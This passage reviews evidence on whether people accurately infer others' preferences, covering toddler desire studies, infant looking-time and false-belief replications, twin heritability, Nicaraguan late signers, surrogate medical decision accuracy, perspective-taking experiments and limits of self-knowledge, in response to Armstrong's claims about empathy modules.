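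Al-Shawaf, in *Beyond the Evolution Versus Learning Fallacy*, argues that "evolved" and "learned" are compatible explanations. Laboratory-raised monkeys, for example, quickly learn to fear snakes by watching another monkey panic at one, but they don't learn to fear flowers this way. Natural selection seems to have made the fear of snakes easy to learn. Everyone can agree that natural selection also produced brains that can learn about other people, so Armstrong's claim is interesting only if selection supplied something more specific, such as a tendency to treat a smile as a sign of liking.

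### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested when children begin to understand that other people's tastes may differ from their own. They gave toddlers a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and over 90 per cent preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods and acted delighted by one and disgusted by the other. She said "Mmm!" and "Eww!" but avoided words like "yummy", which only some of the children might have known. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

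Half the children saw her enjoy the crackers, and the rest saw her enjoy the broccoli. To give her broccoli, a child had to work out from her earlier reaction that she wanted something the child found unappetising.

| | 14-month-olds | 18-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 81 | 78 |
| Children who gave her any food | 26 | 55 |
| Correct when she liked crackers | 72% | 76% |
| Correct when she liked broccoli | 13% | 69% |

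The younger children usually gave the experimenter crackers whichever food she had liked, while the older ones usually gave her the food she had liked. This famous result depends on very few children. Going by the percentages, when she liked broccoli, 1 of the 8 younger children who responded gave it to her, compared with 18 of the 26 older ones.

Most of the younger children gave the experimenter nothing, and they refused more often when she liked broccoli (81 per cent) than when she liked crackers (54 per cent). Repacholi and Gopnik suspect that some of them were bothered by an adult who wanted broccoli. These children may have noticed that her tastes differed from theirs without yet knowing what to do about it. Others probably didn't want to share with a stranger. Nine of the 26 younger children who responded held out some food and then pulled it back.

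Among the older children, age still made a difference. When the experimenter liked broccoli, half of those younger than about 18 months and 1 week made the wrong choice, compared with only 8 per cent of the rest. With 26 children, it is hard to tell whether the improvement was gradual or sudden, which might suggest a module switching on.

The older toddlers may also have succeeded without thinking about what the experimenter wanted. A child could remember that broccoli had made her smile and offer it to see the smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the younger children could have done this too, and that the children laughed at her disgust and seemed to find it more entertaining than her smile. The second reply seems stronger, because memory improves between 14 and 18 months and the younger children may not have remembered her reactions as well.

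Parents report this understanding at a later age. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked parents what their children understood at ages up to 47 months. The results suggest that half of children know their own desires by 8 to 9 months, but that it takes until 28 to 29 months for half to understand that other people may want something different. Parents may notice the ability late, or they may expect a child to do more than hand someone the vegetable that person prefers. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) also say that the evidence conflicts on when toddlers understand preferences.

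According to parents' reports, half of children were aware of other people's emotions by 12 to 13 months and of their own by 18 to 19 months. This is the reverse of the order we might expect if children learned about other people by first understanding themselves. But it is only weak evidence against the reuse claim, because parents can see a child react to someone else's tears more easily than they can see her recognise her own sadness.

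### Teaching infants that tastes differ

A child could learn that tastes differ by watching people choose. Lucas and colleagues propose a mathematical version of this idea in *The Child as Econometrician* (2014). In their account, children start with a simple model in which everyone wants the same things and adopt a more complicated one once they have seen enough people disagree.

To see why this might take a while, suppose a toddler called Nina is 95 per cent sure that everybody shares her tastes. Suppose also that the choices she sees will match hers 90 per cent of the time if she is right, with the rest being slips, and 50 per cent of the time if everyone has their own tastes. By Bayes' rule, one mismatch reduces her confidence to 79 per cent, and a second to 43 per cent. But most people do like crackers, so most of what Nina sees will support her original view. If 7 in every 10 choices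 match hers, it will take about 40 choices for her confidence to fall to roughly 50 per cent.

On this account, an experimenter could speed up the change by showing infants more disagreement. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, first gave a version of the broccoli test to 55 infants, nearly all aged 14 to 17 months. Only 15 gave the experimenter the food she liked, while 34 gave her the wrong food and 6 gave her nothing. The result confirms that infants of this age usually fail, but it doesn't show whether 18-month-olds succeed.

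The 40 infants who had failed then watched two experimenters react to toys and foods. Half saw the experimenters disagree, with one saying "Yay!" to a toy dog and "Eww!" to a truck, and the other doing the opposite. The rest saw them agree. Immediately afterwards, 7 of the 20 infants in each group passed a new food test. The next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen disagreement passed, compared with 7 of the 20 who had seen agreement.

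The experiment was small, and the training made a difference in only one of the two tests, although Doan and colleagues had expected it to help in both. If the result holds up, a few minutes of watching people disagree can help infants towards understanding something months earlier than they otherwise would. That would be surprising if the understanding appeared on a fixed biological timetable.

But to learn from the training that people like different toys, the infants already had to take "Yay!" as a sign of liking. That ability might have evolved, even if infants discover for themselves that tastes vary.

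### What younger infants expect

Infants too young to hand someone food may still show what they expect by how long they look. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants of 5 and 9 months a hand repeatedly reaching for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for a different toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy. They seem to have expected the person to keep reaching for the same toy. They showed no such expectation when a mechanical grasper replaced the hand, and the effect was weaker in the 5-month-olds.

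In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues showed infants a cartoon character that would jump over a higher barrier to reach one target than to reach another. When the character could later choose freely between the two, the infants looked longer if it chose the target it had made less effort to reach. They seem to have expected it to choose the other. Adults reason the same way when they conclude that a woman who walks past one café to reach another must prefer the second.

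Results on how infants judge other people's behaviour are less secure. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) describes experiments in which a character tried to climb a hill while one figure helped it and another pushed it back down. Six-month-olds tended to reach for the helper. Some laboratories failed to reproduce this, although a meta-analysis supported the effect. In 2025, Lucca and colleagues reported a much larger test by ManyBabies, an international group of infant laboratories. Of 567 infants in 37 laboratories, 49 per cent chose the helper, about what we'd expect if they chose at random. An infant might still understand what the climber wanted without caring who helped, so the result weakens claims about early morality more than claims about E.

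To judge what someone wants, an observer has to allow for that person's false beliefs, and the evidence that toddlers understand such beliefs has also weakened. An influential study from 2007 reported that 25-month-olds look towards the place where a mistaken person is about to search. Josef Perner and colleagues failed to reproduce this with 48 two- and three-year-olds. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, then tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months with the original materials. Only about half looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs. The test therefore doesn't reliably get toddlers to predict actions, so their failure is weak evidence about whether they understand beliefs.

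Other methods have produced mixed results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) confirmed that 2-year-olds are sensitive to what another person doesn't know, but found no sign that 18-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs. *Actions do not speak louder than words* reports that 2-year-olds ignored an adult's false belief when they chose which object to hand over. Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate argue in *Invited commentary* that differences in procedure may explain many of the failures, and that children in some studies may not have been paying attention. Southgate, who led the 2007 study, also took part in the replication by Kampis and colleagues, so the doubts about this test don't come only from critics.

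Even the more secure results would be weak evidence that an ability is innate. A 10-month-old has been awake for roughly 3,000 hours and has spent many of them watching people reach for things. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) put Velcro mittens on 3-month-olds, who were too young to grasp things, so that toys stuck to their hands. After only a few minutes of picking up toys, these infants seemed to recognise what another person was reaching for, while infants who had not yet used the mittens did not. An infant's own actions may therefore help her understand other people's, as the reuse claim suggests.

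An ability that appears late may still be innate. Beards, for example, evolved by natural selection but don't grow until puberty. To separate innate abilities from learned ones, we would need to compare people who have had very different experiences, or people who have different genes.

### What twins can show

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in some ability, genetic differences probably contribute to differences in that ability. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a population that comes from genetic differences, is:

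h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Here each r is the correlation between twins' scores. If the correlations are 0.50 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins, heritability is 0.30.

The largest early twin study, *Origins of individual differences in theory of mind* (Hughes and colleagues, 2005), tested 1,116 pairs of 5-year-olds and found that most of the variation between children came from their environments. An earlier and much smaller study of 3-year-olds had found a strong genetic influence. In a 2020 meta-analysis of twin studies, Abramson and colleagues estimated the heritability of cognitive empathy (understanding what others think and feel) at about 27 per cent and that of emotional empathy (sharing others' feelings) at about 48 per cent. Armstrong's E is closer to cognitive empathy, although the tests often asked people to recognise emotions rather than preferences.

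These figures can't show whether the ability evolved, because heritability measures how much of the difference between people is due to genes. Humans evolved to have two legs, yet the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, because people with fewer than two have usually lost one through accident or disease. Likewise, if everybody inherited the same E, genes would explain none of the differences between people's E. A high heritability would count slightly against Armstrong's claim that the modules hardly vary, because it would mean that genetic differences make some people better at inferring preferences than others.

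Heritability can also be high for abilities that natural selection did not produce. Genetic differences explain a good deal of the variation in how well children learn to read, but writing is only about 5,000 years old.

### Late signers and the comparison with reading

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that people learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, a comparison she and Chris Frith set out in *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014). Children learn to read because adults teach them, yet skilled readers use a particular brain region in much the same way as each other, some children have a specific difficulty with reading, and reading ability is heritable. Similar facts about theory of mind have persuaded many people that it is innate, but Heyes thinks that adults teach children about minds too, largely through conversation. She accepts that infants inherit some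 useful starting points, such as an interest in faces and a powerful general ability to learn.

If Heyes is right, people who grow up without such conversations should have difficulty understanding minds. Deaf children with hearing parents provide a test, because many have nobody to sign with when they are small. These children tend to pass false-belief tests years later than hearing children, while deaf children who learn to sign from deaf parents pass them at about the usual age.

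Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, studied deaf adults in Nicaragua, where schoolchildren had begun creating a new sign language in the late 1970s. The oldest signers had learned an early form of it with few signs for thinking and knowing. As adults, they usually failed a false-belief test that required little language, while younger signers, who had learned a richer form, did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more signs for mental states and also improved on the test. They had spent more than twenty years among other people before then, so social experience alone had apparently not been enough for them to do well on it.

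The study was small, and false beliefs are only part of what E handles. Late signers do much better with preferences. In 2005, Peterson, Wellman and Liu gave deaf and hearing children a series of theory-of-mind tests. In the easiest, children had to predict which snack a character would choose when his tastes differed from their own. Late-signing deaf children usually passed this test first, as hearing children did, although they passed the harder ones at a later age.

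Hoicka and colleagues cite similar evidence from hearing children in different countries. American and Australian children usually understand desires first, then beliefs, then knowledge. In China, Iran and Turkey, children tend to understand knowledge before beliefs. What children hear from adults may change the order of the later steps, but children seem to understand desires early even when their conversations with adults are different or mostly missing.

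This is better evidence for an inherited basis than the age at which infants pass a test, but children everywhere can see people reach for some things and push others away. Wants may be easier to learn about than beliefs, because a child can see her brother grab the bear but can't see his mistaken belief that it is in the cupboard.

Nativists, who think much of this ability is innate, also object to Heyes that a teacher cannot point at a want as she can at a letter. They argue that a child must therefore have some idea of wanting before she can learn from what her mother says about it. The broccoli study gives them some support. About 80 per cent of the 18-month-olds were not yet saying words such as "want", and those who did were no more likely to choose correctly. Children with siblings, who had presumably seen more conflicts over what people wanted, did no better either. But toddlers understand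 many words before they say them, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of conversation.

Heyes's account therefore seems more plausible for beliefs than for preferences. If so, the ability to see that a man wants to hit somebody may be more innate than the ability to see that he has mistaken his victim for someone else.

### Whether "want" is like "flooping"

Even if children start with some innate ability, it might not be specific to motives. A commenter called steve2152 argued that nobody needs a special module to understand what a motive is. In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong credits steve2152 with another point from the same exchange of comments, that dehumanising people is the opposite of attributing human motives to things.

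The commenter imagined a new factory worker whose experienced colleague, Alice, whacks a machine and says it has been "flooping" again. After seeing this many times, the worker notices that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and often has a loose belt. He then knows roughly what flooping is, though neither he nor Alice can classify every borderline case. The commenter thought people learn "doorknob" this way. Even an alien, the commenter thought, could learn "wants to take a walk" from enough labelled examples, and could eventually learn the general idea of wanting.

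Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, while motives are interpretations that we put on agents, so the alien has nothing to discover. The commenter answered that this did not affect the proposal. The alien would first learn to predict human behaviour, then use people's labels to work out which patterns they call wanting. Its own assumptions would matter less as it got more labels, and with an astronomical number it could look up the answers.

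I think the commenter is right that the theorem doesn't rule this out. The labels contain the normative assumption the theorem requires. When people label Ruth's choice of tea as wanting tea, they have already rejected the account in which she hates it. The alien can therefore learn the assumption from the labels without a human brain, and a child might learn it from her parents in the same way.

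Even if each generation learned labels such as "want" from the one before, we would still need to explain why the earliest speakers used them as they did, and why unrelated languages have words with much the same meaning. A shared inherited tendency would explain both. So would the fact that people everywhere feel their own wants, and could have applied such a word to themselves before applying it to others.

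Infants would also need labels they could understand before they learned to talk. An adult's "Mmm!" might serve, but only if infants took it as a sign of liking. They might be born doing so, or they might learn to by noticing that they make similar sounds when they enjoy something.

### Whether empathy comes free

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge argues that empathy in the ordinary sense is a by-product of how mammals learn. An animal can't experience every situation, so its brain has to learn to predict how rewarding a new one will be from how similar it is to familiar ones. "I am eating" and "you are eating" are similar, so an animal that finds the first rewarding may also find the second somewhat rewarding. Natural selection wouldn't have had to create this tendency, though it could later strengthen or weaken it.

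In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes replies that brains can tell similar situations apart. Tofu and feta look alike, but a person who likes tofu doesn't keep liking feta after finding that it tastes horrible. When Byrnes eats tofu, he tastes it and feels full, but when his friend Ahmed eats it, Byrnes tastes nothing and stays hungry. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but her brain would soon learn that she doesn't feel other people's hugs. Byrnes therefore thinks that lasting concern for others requires a specific evolved mechanism.

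His argument seems right about learning from one's own rewards. But Armstrong's E only has to estimate what people want, and the two writers disagree much less about that. Millidge thinks any brain with enough capacity and experience will learn to represent other people's mental states, because doing so makes their behaviour much easier to predict. Byrnes accepts that people naturally think about others' situations by analogy with their own, and disputes only whether this makes them care.

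If both are right about this, people might not need a specially evolved module for estimating preferences. But Millidge's explanation works better for P than for E. The ordinary account of Ruth and the reversed one make the same predictions, so learning to predict whether she will pick tea wouldn't favor either. The analogy Byrnes describes could decide between them. If a child represents Ruth's drinking tea partly with the same brain cells that represent the child's own enjoyment of it, the child will tend to conclude that Ruth enjoys it too. The child would then be assuming that other people are like herself, without having evolved a mechanism for that purpose.

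### Whether E and P evolved together

Armstrong says in *Is my result wrong* that E and P "have co-evolved". In biology, traits co-evolve when a change in one affects how natural selection acts on another. For example, flowers with longer tubes favour moths with longer tongues, which in turn favour flowers with even longer tubes. Biologists can look for this by checking whether moths have longer tongues in places where flowers have longer tubes.

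A similar study of E and P would first have to measure them separately, perhaps by testing how well twins estimate what a stranger wants and how well they forecast what he will do. Researchers could then examine whether the same genes influence both abilities. This could show a common genetic basis, but not that each module had affected the evolution of the other. To show that, researchers would need to compare related species and check whether changes in one ability tended to follow changes in the other. Armstrong cites no such evidence, and nobody appears to have published any. If people infer preferences by working out which ones would have led them to predict the behaviour they see, E and P may not even be separate modules.

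Co-evolution would also leave the accuracy of E unexplained. Suppose a woman wants to trade figs for her neighbour's fish. She thinks that he hates figs and that he always chooses what he hates, so she correctly predicts that he will accept. She does just as well as someone who thinks he likes figs, so natural selection would favour neither. Even a mother who was wrong about which foods her children enjoyed would have fewer descendants only if the mistake affected how well they ate, and she could see for herself how well they were eating.

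## Patients and their relatives: how often the guesses are right

Frank has had a severe stroke and can't speak. His doctors need to decide whether to put him on a ventilator, and he left no instructions, so they ask his daughter Clare. Most American states direct doctors to a relative in this situation, and the relative is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made.

Clare has to estimate what her father wants from forty years of his behaviour, which is very close to the task Armstrong gives the empathy module. If the accuracy claim is right, her estimate should match Frank's own account. Researchers can check such estimates because patients, unlike the imaginary people in most of the inverse planning experiments, can say what they want while they are still well.

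### Right about two times in three

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what he wants, so they ask people in advance. A patient reads about illnesses he might have one day and says which treatments he would accept. Someone who might have to decide for him, called a surrogate, separately predicts his answers. In one scenario, the patient has spent several months in a coma after a stroke, is on a ventilator and probably won't wake up. The question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops.

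Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted 68 per cent of the patients' answers correctly. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those who were simply next of kin. Surrogates who had already discussed the patient's wishes did no better either.

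Surprisingly, discussion didn't help, though some studies have found that it does. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about his values. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, a more recent study of couples, found that earlier discussions made people more confident that they were deciding correctly, but the researchers warn that this might not reduce mistakes. Perhaps families mostly talk in general terms. If Frank once said that he never wanted to be a burden, Clare still has to work out whether a week on a ventilator would count.

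Surrogates may also do worse in a real hospital, where they are frightened and have to take in unfamiliar medical facts. Some don't try to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates cared more about the patient's well-being than about what the patient would have preferred. Clare, for example, might ask for the ventilator even though she knows her father would refuse it.

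### What someone could score without knowing the patient

We can't judge how well relatives know each other from a score of 68 per cent without knowing how much patients differ. If 70 out of 100 patients want a certain treatment, a visitor who has never met any of them can guess "yes" every time and be right 70 times. The table compares this visitor with two groups of relatives.

| Who is guessing | Number of "yes" guesses | Right about the 70 who want it | Right about the 30 who don't | Total right |
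|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor who always says "yes" | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Relatives who say "yes" at random, 70% of the time | 70 | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Relatives who know something about the patients | 60 | 50 | 20 | 70 |

The well-informed relatives and the visitor have the same score. When these relatives say "yes", they are right 83 per cent of the time (50 out of 60), which is better than the visitor can do, but they score no higher overall because they say "no" too often. A score no higher than the visitor's therefore gives no evidence that relatives know the individual patient, but it doesn't prove that they know nothing.

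Statisticians often use a measure called kappa to separate these cases:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance is what the guesser would score by assigning the same number of "yes" answers to patients at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is 0 for the visitor and the random guessers, and about 0.35 for the well-informed relatives.

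*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports the answers of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, who imagined that the patient had just had a stroke. Three of the four scenarios offered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and one alternative, which was no treatment in one scenario, a procedure to remove the clot in another, and a standard clinical trial in the third.

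| Alternative to the drug | Patients who preferred the drug | Surrogates who predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 97.5% | 96% |
| Procedure to remove the clot | 90.5% | 87% |
| Standard clinical trial | 78.5% | 74% |

In each case, guessing "the drug" for every patient would have been right more often than the surrogates were. Only five patients would have refused the drug when the alternative was no treatment, and the surrogates predicted one of those refusals. Kappa was 0.18, although with so few refusals a couple of different answers would have changed it a lot. In the fourth scenario, about a trial whose design changes as results come in, 100 surrogates said the patient would want to take part, and 43 of those patients would not. Kappa was −0.02, so these predictions were no better than chance.

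Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a similar rule on scenarios from the earlier studies. The rule predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Both figures are above 68 per cent, probably because the researchers had to leave out many of the harder scenarios. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, had already found in 401 older patients that the most common preference predicted patients' choices as accurately as their chosen surrogates did.

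Surrogates could still know things the rule leaves out. If Clare and the rule are wrong about different patients, doctors would do better to consult both, which is one of the uses Shalowitz and colleagues suggest. They also note that doctors predict patients' wishes even less accurately than relatives do. This may be because relatives know something about the patient that doctors don't, though doctors might also do worse because they have a mistaken idea of the average patient.

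The baseline for these guesses can be high. In *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that 69 per cent of 5,373 older Americans would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. Someone who guessed that all of them would refuse would therefore be correct for about seven in ten, without having met any of them.

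*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over thought their partners wanted with what the partners said. If doctors thought recovery unlikely, 94.6 per cent of participants would forgo life-prolonging treatment, but only 81.3 per cent correctly predicted their partner's answer. Another 8.4 per cent were wrong, and the rest said they had no idea. Participants also predicted whether their partner would want resuscitation and whether they would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. On average, they got 1.9 of the three questions right. Giving the most common answer to each question would have scored about 2.2. Even if participants had guessed whenever they had no idea, and half of those guesses had been right, they would have scored only about 2.1.

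More than 80 per cent of the participants thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well did get about half a question more right, on average, than those who felt they didn't. Part of this difference may be because people who felt ignorant chose "no idea" more often, which counted as a miss. Couples did worst on where the partner would like to die, and 41.8 per cent were wrong even about whether choosing the place mattered to the partner.

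### Knowing people and knowing Frank

The psychologist Lee Cronbach explained in 1955 why a single accuracy score can't show how well somebody knows another person. One part of the score, which he called stereotype accuracy, comes from knowing what people in general are like. Another, differential accuracy, comes from knowing how a particular person differs from others. Two other parts depend on whether a judge's ratings are too high or low overall, and whether the judge knows which people tend to give higher ratings.

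Suppose Frank, Clare and a stranger each rate how much Frank would want three things, on a scale from 0 to 10. The stranger knows only how the average patient answers.

| | Average patient | Frank | Stranger's guess | Clare's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pain relief | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A ventilator | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Dying at home | 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The stranger's guesses correlate with Frank's answers at 0.62, even though they are the same as the average patient's ratings and show no knowledge of Frank as an individual. We can test for that knowledge by subtracting the average patient's rating from each answer and guess, which reduces all the stranger's guesses to 0. Frank's answers become 0, +2 and −3, meaning that he wants a ventilator more than the average patient does and cares less about dying at home. Clare's guesses become 0, +1 and −2, so she has noticed both differences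 but underestimates them.

Armstrong's formula would count the stranger's guesses as good estimates if they came close enough to Frank's own, even though they are based on stereotypes. But someone could get the same guesses from a table of averages without observing Frank, so they provide no evidence of a module that turns his behaviour into an estimate of what he wants.

Other experiments provide better evidence that people know their partners as individuals. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) asked people to predict how someone else would respond to 21 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". In one experiment, participants predicted the answers of either a romantic partner or a stranger they had just met. Among those free to use any strategy, the average correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.33 for partners and 0.07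 for strangers. Both groups could draw on the same general knowledge of people, but it evidently helped little with these statements.

That doesn't quite show that people had learned about their partners by observing them, because couples often have similar opinions, and projecting one's own opinions therefore works better with a partner than with a stranger. Eyal and colleagues point out that married people in Hoch's earlier study would have predicted each other's answers more accurately if they had assumed that their spouse would answer exactly as they did. A fairer test would use only the statements on which partners disagree, or compare couples with pairs of strangers whose opinions are as similar.

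### Imagining another person's view, and asking for it

If Clare isn't sure what Frank wants, people will probably tell her to imagine things from his point of view. Eyal and colleagues described tests of understanding to 336 people, and about two-thirds expected that those told to take the other person's perspective would do better. The researchers then ran 25 experiments to test this.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They looked at photographs of eyes, faces and postures to work out what somebody was feeling, or watched videos to spot fake smiles and lies. Some were told to imagine being the person they were judging, and others were not. Those told to do this tried harder and took longer, but were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation overall. The loss was not consistent across experiments, and in one test of fake smiles they did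 better.

In the next nine experiments, people made judgements closer to everyday life, such as predicting which activities their partner liked or how funny a new acquaintance would find a joke. Imagining the other person's view made predictions slightly less accurate on one measure and made no clear difference on two others.

Imagining being Frank doesn't give Clare any new facts about him. It may stop her from relying on her own view, but she then has to rely on something else, such as a stereotype of old men, which may be no more accurate. In a task about a girl who doesn't know that somebody has moved her violin, taking the girl's perspective did reduce people's tendency to assume that she knew what they knew. It helped there because the researchers had designed the task so that people's own view was wrong.

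In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

| What the predictor did | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
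|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever seemed best | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being the partner | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped a great deal, although people who had asked still didn't know exactly where on the scale their partner would answer. Those who asked about only half of the statements improved on that half but not on the rest. The statements were largely unrelated to each other, so knowing a partner's opinion about Paris helped little in predicting their opinion on policing. Surrogates may benefit so little from earlier conversations for a similar reason. Clare would probably predict Frank's answer very well if she had asked him that exact question five minutes before.

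Predictors in all three groups greatly overestimated how many answers they had right, and the more confident ones were not noticeably more accurate. The feeling of having understood someone is therefore a poor guide to whether one has. This is a problem for Armstrong's everyday argument, in which an observer has that feeling and the other person often agrees.

### Reading thoughts during a conversation

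The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to test how well people understand each other as they interact. Two people chat while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes it down. They then watch it again and, at each of the other person's stops, guess what that person was thinking. Independent raters give a guess 2 points if it has essentially the same content as the thought, 1 if it is similar, and 0 if it is different.

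Strangers typically score about 20 per cent of the available points, while close friends and married couples score roughly 30 to 35 per cent. These scores are much lower than the surrogates' 68 per cent, but the task is much harder. A surrogate often has only two answers to choose from, whereas someone in conversation could be thinking about almost anything. A stranger could not easily use a rule about the average person to guess correctly that someone is wondering whether he locked his car.

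Friends' advantage seems to come largely from what they know about each other's lives. If a man goes quiet when someone mentions Leeds, a friend may know that his ex-wife lives there. So knowing someone for years helps, although even couples miss most of what their partners are thinking. The method also covers many thoughts and feelings that aren't preferences.

### Whether patients know what they want

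All of these studies treat the patient's own answers as correct, but patients change their minds. When Emanuel and colleagues asked 495 outpatients and 102 members of the public about treatments in the 1990s, 77 per cent of their choices were the same one to two years later. If Frank is like them, even a daughter who remembered all his answers from last year would get only 77 per cent of this year's right. Compared with that, the relatives' 68 per cent looks less like a failure to understand the patient.

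People also predict their own behaviour unreliably. Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale. Eighty-three per cent said they would, and the students expected 56 per cent of their peers to buy one. In fact, 43 per cent did. The students overestimated both figures, but they were much closer about their peers than about themselves. If a student said she would buy a flower and then didn't, a roommate who had predicted this correctly would be marked wrong when compared with the student's own answer. The accuracy claim covers both matching what people say and predicting what they do, and the two can conflict.

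Nisbett and Wilson raised a deeper doubt in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, none mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

In another study they describe, students read about a woman applying for a job. Some read that she was attractive, for example, or that she had spilled coffee during her interview. The students rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. The researchers calculated the real effects by comparing students who had read a detail with those who hadn't. A separate group, given only a short description of the task, guessed each detail's effect. The students' explanations closely resembled these outsiders' guesses, even where both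 were wrong. When the students were right, as they were about how her academic record affected their view of her intelligence, the outsiders were right too.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same general beliefs that an outsider would use. Suppose Clare says that Frank would refuse a ventilator because he hates depending on others, and Frank says the same. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, both might have got this explanation from a common belief about proud old men, so their agreement might not mean that Clare has discovered something about Frank.

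Choice-blindness experiments support the same conclusion. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In a later experiment, people who had accepted a switch became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the pair again.

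### In defence of self-knowledge

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they feel, want and are attending to. They denied only that people can observe the processes that produce their judgements. A shopper can know that she prefers the stockings on the right without knowing that their position made her prefer them. Eyal and colleagues rely on the same distinction to defend asking people what they think. They argue that reports of conscious beliefs and attitudes remain the best predictors of behaviour, even though people's explanations of their own thinking can be wrong.

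The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the method in 1978. Each student in the job study read only one version of the application, so she could not know how she would have rated the woman without the spilled coffee. The researchers compared her explanation with an average effect across many students, which may not have been the effect on her. Ericsson and Simon (1980) held that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while having them, but start to fill in gaps when they have to explain them later.

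A person whose explanation matches an outsider's guess may still have access to their own mind. If a man says he drank water because he was thirsty, any onlooker would have guessed the same, but he can still feel his thirst. Nisbett and Wilson's stronger evidence comes from cases where the person and the onlooker give the same wrong explanation.

In the choice-blindness experiments, people had little reason to care which face they picked, and few would suspect a researcher of secretly switching the pictures. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, people detected the switch 80 per cent of the time. They had evidently remembered much about their choices that they didn't use when asked for a quick explanation. Similarly, a patient who has thought about ventilators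 for years may be harder to mislead than someone comparing two unfamiliar faces.

### The last term of Armstrong's formula

In Armstrong's last term, E_K(ȟ_K), K judges his own preferences with the help of his private deliberations. But if he ignores these and explains himself as an onlooker would, he is really using his visible behaviour, h_K. The formula then becomes:

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(h_K)

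K is now only a third observer of his own behaviour. His agreement with H and J shows that all three interpret behaviour in a similar way, which is the observer agreement claim, but it no longer shows that any of them is right. The same result would also support the reuse claim, because K would be assessing himself with the mechanism he uses to assess other people.

How far this affects Armstrong depends on what K has to report. On Armstrong's account, a person prefers whichever option they are thinking of as better, and they may know which one that is even when they can't explain the preference. The red-faced man can know that he wants to hit somebody even if he is wrong about what made him angry. For wants like his, the last term can still mean what Armstrong intended.

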